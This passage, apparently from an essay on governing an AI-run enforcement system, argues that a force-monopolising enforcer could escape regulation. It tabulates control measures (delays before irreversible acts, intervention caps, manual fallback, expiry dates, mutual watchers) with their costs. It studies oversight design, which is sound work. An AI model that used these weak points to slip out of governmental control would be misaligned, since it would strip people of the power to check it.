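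Regulators can force a bank to hold more capital because the state is more powerful than the bank. If an enforcer had a near monopoly on force, its regulators might be unable to make it keep reserves or respect a cap. Governments would have to impose such limits through the equipment they give it, for instance by providing few drones, or keep some force of their own.

Most of these designs have much smaller drawbacks against slow threats than against fast ones. Each also adds rules or parts that could interact with the others, so using all of them together would not necessarily be safest.

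| Option | What it weakens | Enforcement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow remit | Unforeseen interactions between rules and subsystems | All threats outside the bottleneck |
| Staged updates with a held-back group | Common-cause failures from a bad update | New weapons go unrecognized in some places for a time |
| Delay before irreversible acts | Tight coupling | Threats that leave less time than the delay |
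| Cap on simultaneous interventions | Cascades and mass wrongful enforcement | Some of many simultaneous attacks, or a real attack hidden among decoys |
| Manual fallback | Dependence on the AI | None if staff practice in parallel |
| Expiry date | Accumulated risk and dependence | All of it after the date, unless governments renew it |
| Mutual watchers | Dependence on a single center, though they add a path for cascades | Some speed, if watchers must confer; coverage, when they disable one another by mistake |
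| Buffers that grow with reach | Damage after a failure | None directly, but reserves cost money |
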